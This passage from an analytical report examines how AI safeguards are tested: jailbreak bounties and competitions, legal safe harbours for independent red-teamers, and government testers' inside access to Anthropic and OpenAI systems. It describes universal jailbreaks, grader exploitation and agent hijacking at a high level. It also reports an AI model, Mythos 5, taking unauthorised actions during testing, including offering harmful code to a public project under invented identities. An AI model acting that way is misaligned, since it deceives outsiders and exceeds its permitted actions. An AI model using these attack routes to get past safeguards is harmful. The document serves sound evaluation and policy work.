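The weakest assumption is that each attempt is independent of the others. If one person posts a universal jailbreak, everyone's E drops to nearly zero at once, and Tansy's expected successes rise from 0.8 a year back towards 4.1. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. With their example numbers, expected harm takes three months to pass the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers still have a lot of other work to do. The developer in their example promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of seeing the danger, a period Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

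On those numbers, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. That may be enough if it is on a public forum, but a small group could keep one private for longer, even though the developer offers to buy jailbreaks on black markets. The simulation also assumes that the release does not lead more people to try. An easy method might well attract more people, and if the 100 became 200, Tansy's 4.1 would become 8.2.

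The baseline is another problem. The calculation compares a world with the assistant to one without it, so the result depends on what else attackers can use. If a rival model gives the same help for $58, a new assistant adds little harm by this measure, even if its defence is poor. Every developer could point to the other models to argue that its own adds little, while the total harm grew. A government that used the method to approve products would need to consider the total harm as well as the harm each product adds.

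The method also needs the developer to have time to react, which it has when the attacker must ask many questions over weeks or months. If a few answers could lead to serious harm within days, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues do not solve that case.

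## Letting the public attack: bounties, competitions and unapproved tests

Developers can invite outsiders to attack their defences instead of relying on a small hired team. They usually do this through a bounty, which pays for each reported fault, or through a competition with prizes. The organiser decides who may enter, what they attack and which successes earn money, and each choice affects what the result can show. Other outsiders test products without permission and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

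### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check messages to Claude and its replies. Two of the tests in which outsiders attacked them are easy to confuse, although they had different rules and outcomes. Both used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and involved the bounty company HackerOne, and Anthropic's February 2025 announcement covers both. Willison called the second a "public continuation" of the first.

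The first was a private bounty that finished before Anthropic published its paper on the classifiers in January 2025. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic usually quotes "more than 3,000 hours", which is the bottom of that range.

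Participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for one method that would get answers to all of them. Anthropic told them how the defence was designed. A language model marked each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its method got answered, but no method got answers to all ten.

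Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. His criticism applies more to the headline than to the prizes, since nearly all of the $95,000 Anthropic paid out was for partial successes. The paper also includes the partial results, in which nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

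The target was also stricter than the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires success on the vast majority of queries in a field. A method that got answers to nine questions would arguably have met that definition, but it would not have counted as universal in the bounty.

Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports, because real attackers can use several methods, but did not combine reports from different people. Four reports contained a passing answer to the most resistant question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A group that pooled these reports would therefore have had a passing answer to every question.

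However, some of those answers would have been of little use. When the team read the highest-scoring reports, it found that participants had mostly exploited the grader, which was easier to beat than the classifiers. Very long replies gained marks just by being long, and some participants had softened the question so that it asked for something nearly harmless.

One report seemed to pass all ten questions because of a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but anyone making a claim about the whole product would have to count it, because a criminal can use the extra text whichever part failed.

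In the bounty, attackers spent several thousand hours without producing a universal jailbreak of the prototype classifier. The biggest limit on this result is that the classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so few customers would have put up with it.

### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, the public could try to jailbreak a guarded Claude on a web page. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a program marked each attempt. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

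The defence held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants passed every question. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It judged another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two methods did not meet its definition of universal. Anthropic then added prizes for the two entrants who had not won an original prize.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
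| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could enter | 405 people invited from 800 applicants | The public |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | More than 10,000 in all, about 3,700 of them by the 339 |
| Passed every question | Nobody | 4 entrants |
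| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic's main figures for the demonstration cover only the 339 people who passed at least one question, because it wanted to know how the system did against people with some skill. About 1.2% of them passed every question. The share among all 13,960 users was 0.03%, but many of those users may have typed a few messages out of curiosity. Neither figure measures a determined attacker's chance of success.

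The two results look contradictory, but luck could account for much of the difference. The 339 found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such discoveries come at random at that rate, the chance of finding none in the private bounty's 4,720 hours is

e^(−4,720 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 28%

The demonstration may also have been easier. It had fewer questions and many more participants, who could find out whether an answer had passed without waiting for a report. The announcement does not say whether the classifiers were the strict prototype or a later version that refused far fewer harmless requests.

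Anthropic lists two advantages that participants had over real attackers. They learned from the grader when an answer was good enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, and they limit what the break proves about a monitored service. Unlike the private bounty, however, the demonstration showed that a universal jailbreak of this kind of defence existed and that people with no inside access could find it within a week.

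### One bounty, four systems

Anthropic kept using bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four systems, each tested on eight questions. They class a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the questions, and as universal if it gets passing answers to all eight.

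| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies (the 2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the message | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
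| A probe of the model's internal states, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The first row shows why the 44% refusal rate mattered. Anthropic had rebuilt the 2025 design to refuse very little, and testers found four universal jailbreaks, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. The prototype's clean record did not carry over to a version that customers could use. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions guarded different models and the later one may have faced more queries.

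The last row shows the system Anthropic considers ready for use in its products. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, with up to $35,000 on offer. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues conclude it is the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on one discovery.

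A rough check is to ask how often a weaker system would have done as well by luck. If discoveries are independent and testers would expect to make m of them, the chance that they make one or none is

e^(−m) × (1 + m)

At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and the formula gives a chance of about 12%. At the third system's rate, they would produce an average of 1.7, and the chance is 48%. The bounty is therefore moderate evidence that the final system beats the 2025 design, but almost no evidence that it beats the third system. There is stronger evidence that the final system has a much lower running cost, about an eighth of the third system's.

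Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their marking guides. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones. Testers then had less reason to report a method that worked on only a few questions, so a fall in such reports would not show that the defence had improved.

Free access to a strong model also attracts people who want to use it for ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone who might have joined to use Claude that way. Without that filter, thousands of harmless queries could have made the rate of discoveries look lower.

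The zero for the third system is the most misleading figure in the table. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty did find them, with substantial effort and automated tools. A month after the paper came out, the UK AI Security Institute published its automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers. A bounty tests a system only against people who choose to enter, and these results suggest that the most capable attackers may not be among them.

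A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily give the attacker the full abilities of the undefended model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that got past the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from the usual 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

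### What OpenAI and Gray Swan pay for

In March, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It sends some kinds of jailbreak research to private campaigns, and in July it made one of these permanent as the Bio Bounty Program (OpenAI, 2026). By contrast, Gray Swan's Arena is a public website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the new version, which opened on 20 October.

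| | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Gray Swan's Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may enter | Researchers who apply to the public programme | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | The public, including beginners |
| What they attack | OpenAI's products | GPT-5.6 (and GPT-5.5 until 27 July) | Agents with safeguards on, in simulated settings |
| What earns money | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways round account bans | A universal jailbreak that beats a set biology challenge | Prompt injections, in the opening competition |
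| Prizes | No amounts in the announcement | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | $300,000 in total |
| Secrecy | No rule in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement for separate private arenas |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI had rewarded 409 findings since April 2023 through its older bounty for ordinary security flaws. The new programme covers problems that don't count as security flaws but could still cause harm. OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for are mild, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. It may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can fix it. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that flaws that are easy to find or already widely known don't qualify.

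OpenAI's public bounty rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it leaves out many attacks that would be worth making. The rule excludes an injection that works one time in ten, even though such an injection has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. Recent system cards report average success rates of a few per cent or less for a single attempt. The bounty may find the few scenarios where an attack works reliably, but it isn't designed to find attacks that work less often.

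The programme also pays for ways to evade suspensions and bans. Tests on exempt accounts leave out this part of a defence, but the calculation by Clymer and colleagues depends on it. To be useful for that calculation, a report would need to include the time and money it took to regain access.

OpenAI's private bounties look more like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the first of them, which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several different jailbreaks would receive $10,000. Once somebody wins a prize for the first success, everyone else has little reason to continue, so such a prize can show that a jailbreak exists but not how many there are.

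The 2025 bounty's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. With biological weapons there is a good reason for this, since the public gains nothing from a working jailbreak. But the secrecy also hides evidence of how hard the defences are to break. If many skilled people know about a $50,000 reward and nobody claims it, finding a jailbreak probably takes more time and effort than the reward is worth to them. An outsider can't draw that conclusion without knowing how many people tried and whether anyone succeeded, and only OpenAI can publish that information.

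Gray Swan's opening competition is about prompt injections in places such as web pages and forum posts. New scenarios are due every week until 2 November. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI pay for the prizes. Gray Swan also tests models before release for developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It knows the models well as a result, but readers should check whether a sponsor influenced the scenarios or the results.

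Open entry brings in people a developer might never have invited. According to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, the top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the Arena began in September 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacking agents now takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and he says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. Low success rates in a competition could therefore come from stronger models or from weaker attackers.

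The Arena's rules require a person to operate each AI agent in a test, and they bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. This is sensible, since agents have escaped from test environments in 2026. But it presumably rules out attackers who leave a program searching overnight, and such automated searches produced many of the strongest results against other defences.

### What happens to a finding

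The announcements for these bounties describe the prizes but don't specify who owns a submitted attack. In practice, the organisers reuse the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges, taken only from human testers whose exchanges had never been used to train the classifiers, so other testers' attacks evidently had been used. Gray Swan builds benchmarks from the attacks in its competitions.

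The developer can reuse bounty submissions to fix more than the reported faults, which is one of the main benefits of a bounty. But reuse also makes the next test harder to interpret. A classifier trained on last year's submissions should do well against the same people with the same ideas, so a fall in successful attacks may show only that the developer has learned their habits. An organiser can check this by recruiting some newcomers for each round and reporting their results separately.

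The rules on publication matter just as much, because an attack that works on one developer's model sometimes works on another's, as Jain and colleagues found. Read literally, OpenAI's 2025 agreement would stop a tester who found such an attack from warning Google. An exception for confidential reports to other affected developers would allow that warning without making the method public.

### Testing without permission

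Many people test AI products without an invitation from the developer. A researcher may do this because the developer has no bounty, because the bounty excludes the harm they want to study, or because they don't want the developer to control what they publish. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks these researchers faced in March 2024.

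The most immediate risk was losing an account. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and let the companies close the accounts of people who tried them. To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers for work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. It gave no refunds and blocked the credit cards and email addresses of banned users. A researcher who loses an account may also lose the means to do unrelated work.

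A lawsuit was less likely but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue somebody who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue somebody who bypasses a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. How these laws apply to someone who types a cleverly worded message into a chatbot is complicated. Companies had used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against security researchers, and OpenAI had argued in a copyright case that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking.

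A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't stop the state from prosecuting them. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it was written for security flaws, so it may not cover somebody testing whether a chatbot gives racist or dangerous advice. Producing some material, particularly images, can be a crime whatever the purpose.

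These risks also affect the published evidence. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers tended to study Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account, and OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Some chose milder subjects than the ones that worried them most, or shared their results only with friends. Several of the studies described earlier attacked small open models, although those teams often needed the models' internals anyway. If nobody has published a jailbreak of a commercial product, its defence may be strong, or researchers may have been afraid to try.

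The team based these observations on informal conversations among its members and their colleagues. It notes that these conversations missed researchers who had already given up or never started, and who would probably have reported worse experiences. The observations are good evidence that the problem existed, but they can't show how much research it prevented.

### A safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to anyone who tests in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake.

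In return, the researcher would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company's promises would lapse for anyone who broke these rules. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic already offered legal protection for some security research, but each decided for itself whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company could not rely on that protection.

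Developers have two serious reasons to hesitate. One is that they see only a user's messages, and someone checking whether a model will help with a nerve agent sends the same messages as someone who wants to make one. The UK AI Security Institute used accounts exempt from bans to attack Anthropic's classifiers. Such an account would be very valuable to a criminal, who could search for weaknesses in the same way.

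Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, and they propose two ways to handle it. Universities and other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, the developer could keep suspending suspicious accounts but let researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Advance approval would suit large academic projects but would probably miss people like the lawyer from Melbourne. Anyone could appeal, and suspicious accounts would stay suspended in the meantime, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

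The other reason is that methods spread. The 90-day period comes from ordinary software, where the developer can usually fix a fault and send out an update before the details appear. Some jailbreaks have no quick fix, and one that also works on a published model will keep working on every downloaded copy. A universal jailbreak in a public paper could do more harm than the criminal the paper was meant to stop. For the most dangerous subjects, researchers can publish what access they had, how long the attack took and how often it worked, and give the method only to the developers. Readers could not then repeat the test, so somebody independent would need to check it.

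These objections apply mostly to the technical safe harbour. A developer that promises not to sue gives up little, because it can still ban accounts and update its classifiers, and the promise doesn't cover criminals. Developers should therefore offer legal protection to everyone who follows the rules. An exemption from bans removes part of the defence, so it makes sense to limit it to vetted people, at least for research on weapons.

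### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what it covered. In 2024 they found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined, not including Anthropic. Anthropic now handles appeals, but its published figures don't show how many come from researchers or how many of those succeed.

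More recent work has focused on what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Longpre and others addressed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026), and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. One form had seven fields and another had 53. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on several models had to fill in a separate form for each developer, because the recipients did not routinely pass reports on.

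Nine of the 12 channels allow public disclosure. Only three accept anonymous reports, including Anthropic's but neither of OpenAI's. Even an anonymous report may not fully hide the tester, because it usually has to include the prompts, and the developer may be able to use its logs to find the account that sent them. Only one channel gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a tester can break the law just by keeping such material as evidence.

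The team built a form to fix some of these problems. It sends one report to several developers and public databases, accepts anonymous reports and warns testers about illegal material. The form should save researchers a lot of work and help alert every developer whose system has the same weakness, but it cannot stop a developer from banning or suing the person who sent the report.

Testers who look for jailbreaks on their own initiative still have the least certain position. They can report a universal jailbreak to OpenAI, but they may not be paid, because the public Safety Bug Bounty excludes most of what they find and the private programme pays only people accepted in advance. The announcement of the public bounty includes no promise of protection from bans or lawsuits, although companies usually put such promises in a programme's detailed rules.

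## Giving government and contracted testers inside access

Developers give a few outside testers much more access than an ordinary account provides, which may include unreleased defences, internal documents and copies of the model with parts of the protection switched off. These testers can find faults before any customer sees the product, and they can often tell why an attack worked. But they need the developer's consent, and in September 2026 the White House showed that a government can also obstruct their work.

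### What the American and British testers received

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe how the companies let CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test their defences. Both companies took part voluntarily. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, they had earlier signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, which planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to their models.

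| What the testers received | From whom | What it helps them find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes of defences | Both | Faults in the design while the developer can still change it |
| Models with some or all protection removed | Both | Which layer stops an attack, and how much help a successful attack obtains |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | Whether a blocked attempt came close to passing |
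| The written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | OpenAI | Why a monitor let a message through |
| Internal rules and details of the design | Both | Harmful requests that the rules miss, and weak points in the design |
| Accounts without bans | OpenAI | How the other layers cope with a long attack |

The unprotected models are useful partly because a jailbreak can succeed and still produce a poor answer. Suppose a tester gets Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, but the instructions wouldn't work. An outsider can't tell whether Tansy lacks the information, withheld part of it or gave a worse answer because of the jailbreak. A tester with an unprotected copy can ask the same question without a jailbreak and compare the answers. Anthropic's testers used such copies to score harmful replies more precisely. They could also develop an attack on a weakly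 protected version and then refine it against stronger ones, which is much easier than attacking every layer of protection at once.

Testers who can see a developer's internal rules have to guess much less about what its defences are meant to block. An outsider can see that a classifier blocked one question about a virus and allowed another, but doesn't know whether the developer intended this. Anthropic gave its government testers the specific requests it prohibited, the criteria for judging them, and a list of known weaknesses, so they could spend their time on gaps that Anthropic hadn't already found.

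OpenAI's monitors are models that write out their reasoning before they reach a verdict. If a monitor misclassifies a dangerous question as harmless, a tester who can read the reasoning will see the mistake at once, whereas a user would see only that the question got through.

Anthropic also kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special versions of its system to follow up on the institute's findings.

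### What they found

The government testers found prompt injections that completely bypassed Anthropic's early classifiers, and disguised requests that the classifiers didn't recognise. Anthropic patched the prompt injection weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic decided that fixing this one method would leave similar ones open, so it restructured the defence. Later, the testers built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this work to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

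CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

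UK AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some concerned settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI changed the product's settings, fixed faults in enforcement and retrained parts of its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI concludes that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

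The results are useful, and the fixes suggest that both companies took them seriously. But it's hard to tell how many of the flaws the testers would have missed without inside access. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the design, but it attacked the released product, and a very skilled outsider might have found the same flaws. OpenAI says that some of UK AISI's discoveries would have been much harder to make without inside access. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving an equally skilled team only an ordinary account.

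The accounts also give few figures. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns but doesn't say how long UK AISI spent. The 50% for ChatGPT Agent is the only attack success rate in either account. The governments' statements, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirm that the work took place but add no results. Five months later, UK AISI published the automated attack that beat both companies' deployed classifiers, so the fixes had not removed every weakness.

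### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues make the general case for inside access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has time to try only some inputs, and will tend to choose the ones that come to mind. The auditor may also misread the results. If Tansy refuses three questions about a chemical, the cause might be the subject, the phrasing or a single word, and more questions may not show which.

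White-box access lets the auditor compute stronger attacks, study the model's internal states and retrain the model. Retraining matters because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. If a small amount of retraining brings back detailed knowledge of nerve agents, the developer knows that a jailbreak nobody has found yet might release it too.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. They conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the findings.

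The 2025 testers had plenty of the documents that argument calls for, but only part of the white-box access. Neither company lists its models' weights among the things it provided. The testers still found universal jailbreaks, so an auditor can learn a great deal from scores, documents and unprotected copies. The weights might still have helped, because an attack computed from the model's internals could have exposed other faults, or the same ones in less time.

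*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) follows earlier research in treating documents as part of access. Its three levels run from ordinary queries with basic documents to the weights with full documentation. The 2025 arrangements don't fit neatly on one level, because the testers received details of the security design, which belong to the highest level, but not the weights. Developers could share design documents without the weights in this way, because a design document can be very helpful to a tester and losing it does less damage than losing the model.

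### What a tester could take, lose or break

Developers' main objection is that outside testers might steal their secrets or let them leak. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, for a Google-funded report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. The report covers private evaluators of closed models, not government regulators, but a leaked password would do the same damage if it belonged to a government tester.

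The team rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it.

| Access | Theft of the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending queries and reading replies | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
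| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they are easy to misread. Query access is rated "high" for jailbreaks, but every customer can already query a released product, so letting testers do so adds almost no risk. A developer deciding what access to give testers should consider the added risk, which for theft is greatest when testers can read the model's internals.

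Such a leak has happened before. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody put the full model, including its weights, on a public file-sharing network. This is strong evidence against sending testers copies of a model, but weak evidence against letting them use one that stays on the developer's computers. Most of the report's other examples don't involve third-party testing, because companies disclose few incidents from such testing.

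A test can also hurt people who have nothing to do with it, so a tester's own precautions matter more as the developer removes more protections. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests in which UK AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to argue for accepting it. The person in charge of the project refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and paused some outside cyber tests.

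### Letting testers in more safely

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let auditors run calculations on them through a restricted connection, so the auditors never hold a copy. It can also have auditors work in a secure room at its offices and make them liable for leaks.

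Hurel and colleagues adapt six principles from ordinary computer security and divide the work between developers and evaluators. Tansy's maker, for example, could apply them to a six-week test by a contractor:

- least privilege: the testers can read the classifier's scores but cannot change the classifier
- need-to-know: those who test for chemical weapons see only the rules on chemical weapons
- data minimisation: the testers work with invented conversations instead of customers' messages
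- time-bound access: their accounts close automatically at the end of the six weeks
- assume breach: the company records what every test account does and sets the accounts up so that one stolen password opens very little
- proportionality: access to the weights requires a secure room, while access to the scores requires only a company laptop

These measures limit what the testers can do. A team working in a secure room may be unable to use its own attack programs and computing power, and a six-week limit rules out slow searches. If Tansy's maker gives the contractor only three days and a restricted laptop, a clean result means much less. The developer should publish these limits with the result, because readers may otherwise assume that inside access meant unlimited access.

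Some developers may exaggerate the risk of leaks to avoid scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues quote a 2025 British government paper which found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". The reasons included concern about commercial secrets and the lack of an established way to share information. A standard set of access levels and controls would leave developers with fewer excuses for refusing access, but wouldn't oblige them to grant it.

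### Who chooses the tester

A developer that picks and pays its own tester has some control over the result, even if everyone is honest. It can choose which model the tester attacks, how long the test lasts and whether anyone reads the report. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to soften bad findings.

The developer can also hire several testers and publicise the best result. Suppose four teams test Tansy independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one team finds none is

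1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

The company could nearly always announce that a respected outside team had failed to break Tansy, even though an average of two of the four teams would have succeeded. It can prevent suspicion of selective reporting by naming every tester before the tests begin and publishing all the results, with any dangerous details removed.

How much a conflict of interest matters depends on the testers' job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three jobs: checking that the developer's tests were sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding skills that its staff lack. A contractor who does the third job is much like a temporary employee, so it matters little that the company chose them. But if the company cites the contractor's work as independent evidence, readers should know who paid for it and who could block its publication.

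Government institutes do not rely on the developer for payment, but they still need its permission to see the next model. They might lose that permission if they write a critical report. They may also have their own priorities, such as protecting national companies or keeping a powerful model from other countries.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model has relaxed safeguards so that vetted researchers can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, and at launch only selected US organisations could use it. UK AISI did not get to test it before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

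Anthropic gave no specific reason, but said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The British Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The Financial Times reported that British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

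On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

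The request most likely explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says so outright, and Politico thought that Anthropic had complied, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. The consistent policy the official described is also hard to reconcile with two earlier cases. UK AISI was free to test Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to US organisations, as Ticong points out. It also tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US testers had already finished with those two models, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

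The institute's report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions came out only weeks before its successor launched, so Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a repeat, though there is no direct evidence for this. A general pause in outside testing wouldn't explain the decision, because Anthropic had reportedly let similar US organisations test the new model.

UK AISI could still have examined the same underlying model after release, in the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but with tighter safeguards. Anthropic can retrain a classifier after release. But if a tester finds a fault as deep as the one that made Anthropic restructure its defence, the repair may take much longer, and attackers can use the product in the meantime.

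The US government then reversed its position. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed a report on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. According to LBC, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change.

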